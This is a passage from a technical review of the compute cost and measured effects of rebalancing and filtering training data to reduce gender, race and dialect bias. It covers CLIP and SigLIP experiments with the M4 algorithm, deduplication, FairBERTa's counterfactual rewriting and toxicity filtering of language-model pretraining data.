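Once the labels exist, deciding what to keep takes comparatively little computation. In LAION-400M, giving each woman a weight of 1.2 would even out the numbers of men and women. Balancing several attributes against many words at once requires an algorithm, such as M4 for captioned images, but it processes short lists of labels, not the images.

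### What two filters really cost

The formula leaves out the cost of making the classifier and assumes that all operations cost the same. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to check both points. It describes removing text about dangerous biology rather than social bias, but the work is of the same kind. The model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A classifier checked only the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two entries from a list of 6,178 technical terms.

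Training took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations and the filtering pipeline took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83% as many. About 70% of the filtering operations went into preparing the classifier, mostly into running a larger language model to produce labelled examples. The rest went into reading the training data. Preparation would take the same number of operations for a much bigger training run, so its share of the total would shrink.

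A filter for social bias would probably lose the compute saving from the word list, because a great many web pages mention men, women, nurses or bosses, while few mention filoviruses. If the classifier had read every document, with the same compute per document, the pipeline would have used about 3.5% as much compute as training.

The bill in dollars may also be a larger share than the bill in operations. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI, which makes 2,880 processor-hours. To estimate the hours needed for training, one can use a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

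$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a processor's top speed that a job achieves in practice. If it was 15% to 35%, as Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' model took between 25,000 and 59,000 processor-hours to train. If filtering occupied all 80 processors for the whole day and a half, it used 5% to 11% as many processor-hours as training, well above 0.83%. This is probably because the processors were idle much of the time while the word search ran on ordinary computer chips. Even so, at Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour, the filtering would have cost less than $9,000.

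*FineWeb-Edu* is a larger case. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its educational pages were selected from 15 trillion tokens of web text. Llama 3 70B, a large open language model, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller classifier, built on an existing network with about 110 million weights, learned to predict those scores. Its F1 score, which combines the share of educational pages it found with the share of its selections that were correct, was 82%. This measures agreement with Llama's scores rather than with human readers, so any prejudice in those scores would pass into the filter unnoticed.

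Running this classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours, or $9,000 to $18,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. Training a 10-billion-weight model once on the 1.3 trillion tokens it kept would take 63,000 to 146,000 H100-hours, so filtering would add 4% to 10% to the training time. The formula gives about 4%, because the pool was more than eleven times the size of the final dataset.

Others can then use the curated dataset for free. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers took part of their training data from FineWeb-Edu, which has an open licence. Developers could reuse a dataset rebalanced by gender in the same way, but they would also inherit the judgements of whoever balanced it.

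Testing whether a filter works can take more computation than running it. To compare datasets, the FineWeb team trained a model with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each. By the $6ND$ rule, one such test takes about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, slightly more than the classifier needs to read all 15 trillion tokens. A developer choosing between several ways of balancing gender would have to run several of these tests. Companies already budget for such experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

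### Data that the filter throws away

The amount of data lost varies widely. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 0.9% and 9.4% of documents, depending on how strict they were, while the FineWeb-Edu classifier removed more than 90% of the text. Balancing groups by deletion can remove just as much. If a group makes up 2% of a collection, deleting data from the rest until the two are the same size leaves 4% of the original.

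Such a loss does not necessarily make the model worse. When each was trained on 350 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and one trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33%. But both datasets contain more than 350 billion tokens. A 10-trillion-token training run could use FineWeb without repeating any of it, but would require using every page of FineWeb-Edu about eight times.

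The filter also removed text unevenly, favouring pages on education and history over those on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the filtered text was generally worse at predicting ordinary web pages, and it was also worse at tweets in African American English. Nobody designed the filter to exclude Black writers, but it shows how a filter with a respectable purpose can reduce a group's presence. A filter against offensive language could easily do the same if its classifier mistook a dialect for rudeness.

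*The FineWeb Datasets* also reports that in the unfiltered text, words for religions often appeared in phrases about dating, such as "christian dating". These links were weaker in the educational subset, but "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". Removing nine tenths of the text replaced some stereotypes with others, which is a good reason to measure bias again after any filtering.

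Weighting instances avoids deleting them, but a 2% group would need a weight of 49 to count as much as everyone else combined, and the model would still train on the same few people. Developers could also generate more examples. Queiroz and colleagues cite a project that produced synthetic medical images from 623,712 written prompts, of which 9.4% failed quality control, mostly because the image did not meet the criteria for race. Generated data therefore also need checking by group, which again means relying on the classifier despite its errors.

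Filtering cannot add data that were never collected. Queiroz and colleagues, for example, found no large medical imaging dataset from Africa. Filling that gap means paying for imaging equipment and storage, which cost far more than any classifier. The survey's objection about expense is therefore justified for groups who are missing from the pool altogether.

### Deciding after the model exists

A developer who re-curates after training has to pay for the filter and for a complete new run. The later stages of training also have to be repeated, because they start from the pretrained weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though the estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu used 6,000 H100-hours, about one forty-thousandth as many. Filtering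 ten times as much text would have added only 0.02% to the cost of Grok 4.

The cost of training leading language models grows 3.5-fold each year and the computation used grows fivefold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. On that trend, a leading model a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion to train. The cost grows more slowly than the computation because each dollar buys 49% more chip performance every year. Repeating an old run therefore gets about a third cheaper each year, but few companies would want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a fairer version of an outdated model.

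A company that finds a bias in its current model can usually change the data for the next one instead of retraining. Since it would train the next model anyway, it pays extra only for the filter and the tests. That cost is small compared with what such companies already spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Helping the people who use the current model in the meantime would still be expensive.

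A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is in a third position, because it usually has neither the pretraining data nor the money for a new run. If it can reach the model only through the developer's servers, it cannot change the weights either. Parraga and colleagues seem to be writing mostly for such firms. They note elsewhere in the survey that researchers seldom train networks from scratch, and that debiasing at an early stage may mean "wasting" the computation already used for pretraining.

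The premise that re-curation is too expensive therefore holds for users and for developers who want to repair a model they have already trained, but not for developers who are about to train one, as long as a small classifier can do the labelling. Google evidently considered the expense acceptable when it rebalanced the data for its SigLIP 2 image models. The premise is strongest for small groups, subtle stereotypes and people who rarely appear in the data, because these are the hardest to get labels for.

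### Where a medical survey would intervene

Four years after Parraga and colleagues, Queiroz and colleagues made a different recommendation for medical images. They argue that developers have to deal with bias at every stage, from collecting the data to monitoring the model in hospitals. They compare the stages by importance and cost, and judge pretraining the most critical for reducing bias and the most difficult, because of the computing it demands. They class data curation and evaluation as important and comparatively cheap.

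The ranking is a judgement based on a reading of the literature and doesn't include prices, but it agrees with the figures from text filtering. The comparison also assumes that the data already exist. Queiroz and colleagues treat creating medical data as a separate stage with its own high costs.

They don't think curation is enough. Combining images with text can introduce biases that neither has alone, and a model trained on balanced data may still perform worse on patients whose conditions are harder to recognise. Adding a fairness term to the loss during pretraining also requires data on protected attributes, which is scarce. A model that was fair in the laboratory can become unfair as a hospital's patients change. Only 44% of the American institutions in one study they cite had checked their models locally for bias.

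Queiroz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for hospitals with little money. They point out that in November 2024 South America had 0.6% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, and that Africa had no machine on the list. A hospital in Nairobi can adapt a foundation model to its own patients, but developers on another continent will have chosen the original training data.

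## Experiments that rebalance image and caption data

Parraga and colleagues worry that rebalancing the data will harm generalisation, even if a developer can afford to do it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested this in a large experiment on CLIP. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers. Training moves an image's list closer to its own caption's list and further from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a new photograph, a user writes several possible captions, such as "a nurse" and "a doctor", and checks which caption's list is closest to the photograph's.

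Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on ordinary web data and some on versions of the same data rebalanced by gender. Because they could compare models that differed only in their data, this is the most direct test for images of the concern raised in the survey.

### Measuring the two biases

The team measured representation bias and association bias in the data and again in the finished models. For the data, let $s=1$ if an image shows a woman and $s=0$ if it shows a man, let $y=1$ if it shows a particular occupation, and let $\pi$ be the share of women that the developer wants. Then

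$$\text{representation bias} = |\pi - P(s=1)|$$

$$\text{association bias} = |P(y=1 \mid s=1) - P(y=1 \mid s=0)|$$

When there are several groups or occupations, each bias is the largest gap. Association bias is the demographic parity gap with an occupation in place of an acceptance. Reducing both biases to zero would not contradict the theorems about precision and error rates.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured bias in models using probabilities instead of counts. To test for representation bias, they took 8,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images, mostly of objects and animals, and had each model split its probability between "man" and "woman". An unbiased model should on average give the two words equal probability. To test for association bias, they used three sets of photographs of people and compared the probability each model gave to each occupation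 for men and for women.

### How M4 decides what to keep

The team's rebalancing algorithm is called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It corrects the numbers of men and women and their links to occupations at the same time, which random deletion can't do. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs, 60 of men and 40 of women, and that 24 of the men and 4 of the women are engineers. A developer could remove 20 men at random or remove 20 male engineers:

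| | Original | 20 men removed at random | 20 male engineers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Other men | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Female engineers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Other women | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Share of men who are engineers | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of women who are engineers | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both methods leave 40 men and 40 women, but only the one that removes male engineers breaks the link between men and engineering. It also cuts the number of engineers from 28 to 8, so the model has fewer photographs of engineers to learn from.

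M4 looks for a weight $q$ for each image that satisfies two constraints:

$$|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]| \le \epsilon_R \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]| \le \epsilon_D$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and the two $\epsilon$ values are small tolerances. If the target is an even split, each woman counts as $+0.5$ and each man as $-0.5$. The first constraint requires the weighted sum to be close to zero over everyone, and the second requires the same among engineers. If both sums are exactly zero, women make up half of all the people and half of the engineers, so engineering is equally common among women and men.

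Ideally every weight would be 0 (discard) or 1 (keep), but finding the best such selection is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large datasets. M4 therefore allows any weight between 0 and 1 and treats it as the probability of keeping the image. In the example, each male engineer gets a weight of 1/6 and everyone else a weight of 1. Among the weights that meet the constraints, M4 selects those closest to a common value $\eta$, the share of the data that the developer wants to keep. No solution can keep more than 80% of the 100 photographs in the example, and the limit for the real data was about 90%.

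M4 finds the weights by going through the images one at a time. Leaving out an option to favour higher-quality images, it calculates each weight as

$$q = \eta - (v \cdot a + \mu)$$

and replaces any result below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1. The list $a$ records how much the image adds to each kind of imbalance, the list $v$ holds a penalty for each kind, and $\mu$ keeps the average weight near $\eta$. M4 then updates the penalties, using a small step size $\tau$:

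$$v \leftarrow v + \tau\,\frac{q}{\eta}\,a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \tau\left(\frac{q}{\eta}-1\right)$$

Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.8, the step size is 0.1 and the penalties start at zero. The first image shows a male engineer and gets a weight of 0.8. It adds 0.5 to the surplus of men among engineers, so the penalty for that surplus rises to 0.05. Counting only this penalty, the next male engineer gets a weight of 0.775, and a female engineer, who reduces the surplus, gets 0.825. The penalties keep changing until the weighted data are balanced. If no weights can satisfy all the constraints, M4 allows some violations and is designed to keep them small.

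Some earlier methods find all the weights together by solving a linear program, which has a billion unknowns for a billion images. M4 only has to store its penalties and the value of $\mu$. For two gender groups and 50 occupations, there are 204 penalties. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the number of images M4 needs before the penalties settle depends on the number of groups and labels, not on the size of the collection. Once the penalties settle, the developer can apply the formula to any number of further images.

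The labels for gender and occupation came from an image classifier and from a search for certain words in the captions. Each source misses things that the other finds. A caption can identify a woman as a judge when the classifier can't, and the classifier labeled one photograph captioned "a male doctor" as showing a woman. The team kept the two sets of labels separate and removed the correlations between gender and occupation for every pairing of the sets, because merging them can hide a bias. In a made-up example with four images for each of two groups, an occupation appears in two images per group if a label from either source counts. But the image labels alone show it in two images for one group and none for the other, and CLIP's image network could learn that difference.

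### Balancing early or late

The team trained each model on a billion pairs from WebLI, a private Google collection of web images and captions. They compared the original data with two balanced versions. In one, they balanced the numbers of men and women and removed the correlations between gender and occupation. In the other, they also removed the correlations between gender and 42 proxies, such as briefcases, tools and vacuum cleaners, that might link a gender to an occupation indirectly. Some models used one version throughout, while others switched between balanced and original data after 10% or 90% of the training.

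Balancing the data reduced both biases, but adding more data did not. Training for longer on the original data strengthened the association bias. Timing affected the two biases very differently.

Representation bias depended mainly on the data the model trained on last, even if they made up only a tenth of the training. A developer can therefore largely correct a finished model's tendency to favour "man" by training it a little longer on balanced data, as the survey recommends. But the bias returned just as readily when a model trained on balanced data first and the original data last. Someone who fine-tunes a balanced model on ordinary web images could easily undo the correction without noticing.

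Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came first or last. Balancing only the final tenth of training therefore helped much less than balancing nine tenths of it. A late correction might work as well as an early one if it lasted long enough, but it would then take about as much compute as pretraining. Even the short correction in this experiment used about 100 million image-caption pairs, far more than most companies would use to fine-tune a model.

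Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models that used longer lists of numbers and more training data, but it made association bias worse than balancing without them did. The proxies were included because a model may link pilots with men even when the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, since cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think association bias worsened because M4 could not satisfy so many constraints at once. They also note that balancing only some of the relevant proxies can strengthen a correlation instead of weakening it.

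The team found no statistically significant difference in how well the models recognised gender after balancing, on three sets of photographs. Unlike Shen and colleagues' method, which hid gender, M4 only changes how often gender appears alongside other things, so a model can still distinguish a mother from a father.

### What happened to accuracy

The worry about generalisation was partly right. On average, balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption). Both effects were statistically significant, but the gains in classification were small. On Caltech 101, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.2%, or to 89.6% with the proxies.

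The team traced both effects to the number of people in the data. M4 had removed images of people more often than other images, and an object detector found about a quarter fewer adults afterward. Most of the standard classification tests contain few people, so models trained on more objects and animals did better on them. But about 40% of the images in COCO, one of the retrieval tests, have captions that mention people. To check this explanation, the team deleted images of people at random instead of using M4. Classification again improved and retrieval again got worse.

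The damage therefore came from removing examples of people, not from balancing men and women. As an alternative, the team kept the examples and replaced gendered words in the captions, such as "she" and "gentlemen", with neutral ones, such as "the person" and "people". This had much less effect on accuracy, but a model trained on neutral captions also learns less about gendered words. The team left a full study for later.

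The team then balanced data for a stronger model, SigLIP, which learns in a similar way to CLIP but uses a different loss. They first discarded pairs whose captions matched their images poorly, then trained on ten billion examples with and without balancing. This time the balanced model did slightly better on every test of quality:

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, no further training | 77.0% | 77.5% |
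| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, right image among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Largest association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

In the association test, the team gave SigLIP images of one man and one woman and had it pick which one matched an occupation, such as nurse. A score of 38.8 means that for the most biased occupation, the model picked one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was about 65% to 35%.

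Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the half-point gain on ImageNet may be due to chance. They also changed the loss function, the data quality and the length of training at the same time, so it is hard to tell why the drop in retrieval performance disappeared. The result is still good evidence against the claim that rebalancing must harm generalisation, and it comes from a better model than those that showed the harm.

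A 65% to 35% split is still a strong stereotype, and the team conclude that balancing data is useful but not enough. They recommend balancing from the outset, because late balancing reduces association bias less, and combining it with changes to the training procedure or the finished model. They also tested M4 on small tables of data, where the alternatives are easier to compare. When predicting income from census records, M4 cut the demographic parity gap from 18.6 percentage points to 9.1 and raised the error rate from 14.5% to 15.6%. A method that builds fairness into training cut the gap to 1.0 points, with an error rate of 16.4%. Methods that adjust the finished model's decisions cut it to 0.9 points or less, with error rates between 16.9% and 19.9%. One-step training, which the survey advises against, did well here, but this was a single task with a known protected attribute.

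### A hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether larger datasets reduce bias without being balanced by gender. They trained SigLIP models in three sizes on one, ten and a hundred billion image-caption pairs. The models preferred "man" to "woman" for about 85% of random ImageNet images at every dataset size, and more data did not weaken their associations between gender and occupation.

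The extra data did help with less common subjects. In one test, models had to identify where photographs of household items came from after seeing a few examples. A model that trained once on a hundred billion pairs was right 41.7% of the time, while a model that used the same amount of computation to go through ten billion pairs ten times was right 35.9% of the time. On familiar Western tests, the larger dataset made no significant difference. These results give some support to the concern in the survey about discarding data, because a developer who deletes 90% of a collection could make a model less accurate on images from poorer countries and see no change in its ImageNet score.

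Wang and colleagues also rebalanced their data by language. Seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of the collection, and Maori alone 0.001%. They repeated examples until each language reached 1%, which for Maori meant a thousandfold increase. Retrieval in these languages improved considerably, while performance in common languages fell slightly. The average over all the languages tested rose, so this is another case in which changing the mixture did not spoil the model. Many web pages specify their language in their code, so language labels take almost no work to obtain, unlike labels for gender or race.

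### Filters that nobody designed for fairness

Developers already alter their training data for reasons other than fairness, so a model trained without any fairness measures may still not have been trained on raw data. Even the original CLIP data were rebalanced in a sense. *The Benefits of Balance* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI matched captions to a list of keywords and kept a smaller share of the captions that matched very common ones. OpenAI did this to cover more subjects, not to treat groups equally, but developers were already resampling hundreds of millions of captions before Parraga and colleagues called re-curation too expensive.

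Many developers also keep only English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared SigLIP models trained on ten billion examples of either English data or worldwide data with the captions translated into English. The English model scored higher on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%) and on COCO. But it recognised only 43.8% of landmarks from around the world, against 49.5% for the worldwide model, and it labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. On photographs of household items, the English model was 62.4% accurate for the richest homes and 29.9% for the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

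Pouget and colleagues also varied the order of the data. A model trained on worldwide data for the first five sixths of its training and English data for the last sixth scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English model, and 45.9% on landmarks. A model trained in the reverse order, with the English data first, had a similar landmark score of 46.2% but scored only 68.5% on ImageNet. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout worked about as well as training on worldwide data first, but changing the mixture requires a new training run. The team found that 50,000 steps of fine-tuning were often enough to shift a model's strengths, while training from scratch took more than twelve times as much training.

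These results support fine-tuning if the original data were broad. A little fine-tuning can restore a broadly trained model's performance on the standard Western tests, but a narrowly trained model loses some of that performance when it is corrected. Pouget and colleagues distinguish cultural knowledge from stereotypes, which they didn't study. For example, a model that recognises Iranian landmarks could still link Iranians with crime.

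Quality filters can also exclude people. A common one uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matches its image, then discards low-scoring pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of this practice on a public web collection, found that the filter discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. The filter also favoured data from Western countries and made some already scarce groups scarcer. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with a random English sample of the same size, datasets filtered by CLIP scores improved results on Western tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity.

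Removing near-duplicates seems less harmful, since a model should learn little from a second photograph of the same scene. *FairDeDup*, by Slyman, Lee and colleagues, tested SemDeDup, a method that removes half of LAION-400M in this way. SemDeDup sorts the images into 50,000 clusters and keeps one image from each set of near-duplicates within a cluster. Sorting them first avoids comparing every pair of images, which would take about $10^{17}$ comparisons.

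Training on half the data took half the computation, and the right answer was among the model's top five guesses for 89.7% of ImageNet images, down only slightly from 89.9%. But the model's accuracy at recognising occupations became less equal between people who looked masculine and those who looked feminine. Across 52 occupations and similar roles, the average gap rose from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points, and the largest rose from 30.3 to 34.6. The results for skin tone and age were mixed. For instance, the average gap between people with light and dark skin grew, but the largest gap shrank slightly.

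FairDeDup changes only which duplicate is kept. The developer describes groups of people in ordinary language, and an existing CLIP model scores how closely each image matches each description. In every cluster, the algorithm finds the description that the images kept so far match least well, then keeps the duplicate that matches that description best. Slyman and colleagues used 110 descriptions that combined age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. The selection took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors, not counting the time needed to convert the images to lists of numbers and sort them into clusters.

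With this change, the largest gender gap fell to 29.8 points, slightly below its level with the full data, and the average was 10.9. The top-five score on ImageNet stayed at 89.7%, but the average gap between young and middle-aged people rose from 6.3 points with the full data to 7.5. The differences are small, and the team apparently trained only one model on each dataset, so some may be due to chance. The method also relies on CLIP's own representation of each group, and it can't correct an imbalance between clusters. If male and female dancers end up in separate clusters, choosing among duplicates will do little to even out their numbers.

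The survey's argument depends on how much compute re-curation requires. Here it saves more than it uses, because removing duplicates halves the compute needed for training and making the selection fairer adds very little.

### Why curated data can look both better and worse

Two recent surveys of existing models seem to disagree about curation. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They tested how closely each model associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant words and images, for example by comparing European American and African American names. The choice of dataset predicted bias better than model size or design did. Models trained on datasets that had been filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to be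 more biased, especially when a neural network did the filtering.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models and also found that data mattered more than size, but in their tests models trained on curated data did better. They measured each model's accuracy on the group for which it did worst, such as blond men in a test of hair colour, where most of the blond people are women. Models trained on DFN-5B, a dataset filtered by a neural network, had the best average on that test, 86.2%. In another test, which involved identifying types of car despite misleading backgrounds and objects, models trained on a curated dataset averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an uncurated dataset of similar size.

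The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Better captions can help a model recognise a blond man as blond, but they don't stop it from placing Black people's names closer to unpleasant words. Both studies compare models that other people built, which often differ in several ways, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far when they attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation. Their smaller set of matched comparisons does point in the same direction. A developer can't assume that data curated for accuracy will be fair, or that a model that passes one kind of bias test will pass another.

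### Image generators

All these models match images with text, so the training experiments don't show what balanced data would do to a model that creates images. A matching model can give "man" and "woman" nearly equal scores, but a generator prompted for an engineer has to produce a picture of a particular person. If it tends to produce typical pictures, a small majority of men in the data can become a large majority in its output. *Debias Anything* (2026), which proposes a way to steer finished generators, says that diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, reproduce and amplify demographic imbalances in their training data. An imbalance too small to matter in CLIP could therefore matter in a generator.

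There is some reason to expect balanced data to make image generators fairer. Girrbach and colleagues found that gender bias correlated with the data about as strongly in Stable Diffusion as in CLIP. But they counted the images in LAION-400M, while the versions of Stable Diffusion they tested were trained on parts of a larger collection, which they assumed was similar. Some generators also use CLIP to interpret prompts, so a balanced CLIP might make their pictures less stereotyped. Wang and colleagues connected their image networks to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, but they measured its task performance, not the bias in its answers. To test the effect on generators, someone would have to train the same generator on the original and balanced data and count the people in its pictures.

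## Experiments that change language model pretraining

An editor can change who a sentence is about without altering the rest, which is much harder to do with a photograph. Developers of language models can also remove or add text before pretraining, or change the training objective. Experiments that change the text test Parraga and colleagues' worry that altering the data harms generalisation, while those that change the objective test their advice against one-step debiasing.

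Most of these experiments aim to reduce toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive language, and only a few aim to reduce social bias. The two problems overlap, but either can occur without the other. A model might call every surgeon "he" and every nurse "she" without using abusive language, or it might insult all groups equally. A method that reduces one problem may therefore have no effect on the other, or may make it worse.

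### Changing who a sentence is about

Counterfactual rewriting replaces words that show which group a person belongs to, so "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping". If the training data mentions men who like shopping as often as women who do, the model is less likely to link shopping with women. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) used this method to change references to gender, race and age. They left words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged, because the aim is to break their links with gender.

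Simple word substitution makes mistakes. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", and one rule-based program turned "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". Qian and colleagues instead collected 98,583 rewritten passages from crowdworkers and used them to fine-tune a language model with 406 million weights. Given a passage, a word in it and a new group, this model changes the word and everything else that refers to the same person.

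Swapping genders in a text can make it false, even when the result is fluent. A passage about Queen Victoria became one about a King Victor, who never existed. A swap can also make a label wrong. If hate speech is defined to cover only marginalised groups, an abusive remark about women may count but the same remark about men would not, so a developer training a hate speech detector couldn't keep the original label. The method also weakens accurate links along with stereotypes, because it would treat the link between women and ovarian cancer in the same way as the link between women and shopping.

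### Pretraining on rewritten text

Qian and colleagues pretrained FairBERTa on rewritten text. FairBERTa has the same design as RoBERTa, a model with about 124 million weights that learns to predict missing words. In each passage of 256 tokens, they picked one word at random and changed it to refer to a different group, also chosen at random. The new passage replaced the old one, so the amount of data stayed the same.

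This procedure doesn't aim for an even split. Suppose it changed everyone's gender in a text about 70 men and 30 women, choosing equally often between the two other options. The result would be 15 men, 35 women and 50 people who are non-binary or of unspecified gender. In practice it changes only one person's gender per passage, so part of the original pattern remains.

The team trained FairBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, and again on the full 160 gigabytes of text used to train RoBERTa. They compared it with RoBERTa on three kinds of test. HolisticBias puts different descriptions of people into the same sentences and counts how often the model gives two descriptions significantly different probabilities. WEAT and SEAT check whether the model's internal representations associate groups with particular ideas. CrowS-Pairs measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which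 the model gives the more stereotyping sentence a higher probability. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50, while lower scores are better on the other tests.

| Test (all figures are percentages) | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
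| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Significant associations, WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

FairBERTa did better in ten of the fourteen comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. Every result for gender improved, while the results for race and age were mixed. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is weaker because the team used the released RoBERTa instead of training a new one, so other differences in training may have affected the scores. They also acknowledge that bias tests often disagree and that CrowS-Pairs contains noisy data.

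The rewriting did not make the model less capable. After fine-tuning on six standard tests of language understanding, FairBERTa and RoBERTa both averaged 83.3 with the smaller dataset. With the larger one, FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and RoBERTa 84.3. This is direct evidence against the claim that changing the data must harm generalisation, though only for a small model.

Some of the benefit also survived ordinary fine-tuning. With the larger dataset, changing the group mentioned in a test question changed FairBERTa's answer 3.6% of the time and RoBERTa's 4.7% of the time. The same rewriting model produced both the training text and these altered questions, which may have favoured FairBERTa.

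### Filtering out toxic text

Removing text is simpler than rewriting it, and many developers already filter out toxic pages. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured how this filtering affects a model with 1.4 billion weights. They trained it on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and on three filtered versions of C4. They filtered with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. The mildest filter kept 85% of the documents and the strictest kept 22%.

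The filters reduced toxicity. Given 25 attempts to continue a harmless prompt, the ordinary model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time. This fell to 28% with the mildest filter and 17% with the strictest. Human raters also found less toxicity in text from the models trained on filtered data.

The strictest filter, however, made the model about as bad at predicting web text as an unfiltered model with 417 million weights, less than a third of its size. Accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The mildest filter did far less damage, raising the prediction loss on the least toxic documents only from 2.30 to 2.33.

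Filtering made the models less toxic but, by this measure, more biased, because it raised the loss more for text associated with some groups than others. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, it raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best. It also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African American English and tweets in the English more typical of White Americans.

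Welbl and colleagues trace the problem to the classifier, since such classifiers tend to mistake African American English and mentions of minorities for abuse. Even after the strictest filtering, 30% of the model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Human raters who checked the highest-scoring output from the most heavily detoxified models judged most of it harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which tested other ways of detoxifying models, also found more damage to African American English.

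But people who write in African American English may still benefit from filtering. When the team used tweets in that dialect as prompts, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was only 100 continuations per model, but it suggests a trade-off in which filtering reduces both the abuse these users receive and how much of their dialect the model learns.

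### Which text matters more than how much

A filter that removes 78% of the documents also removes a lot of harmless text, so it is hard to tell whether a model performs worse because it lost toxic material or because it had less training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on this. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections from C4 and the Pile, another large public collection, then fine-tuned them to answer questions on subjects from medicine to common sense. The table compares the C4 results with those of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

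| What the filter removed | Share of text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic text, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic text, medium filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic text, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality text, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
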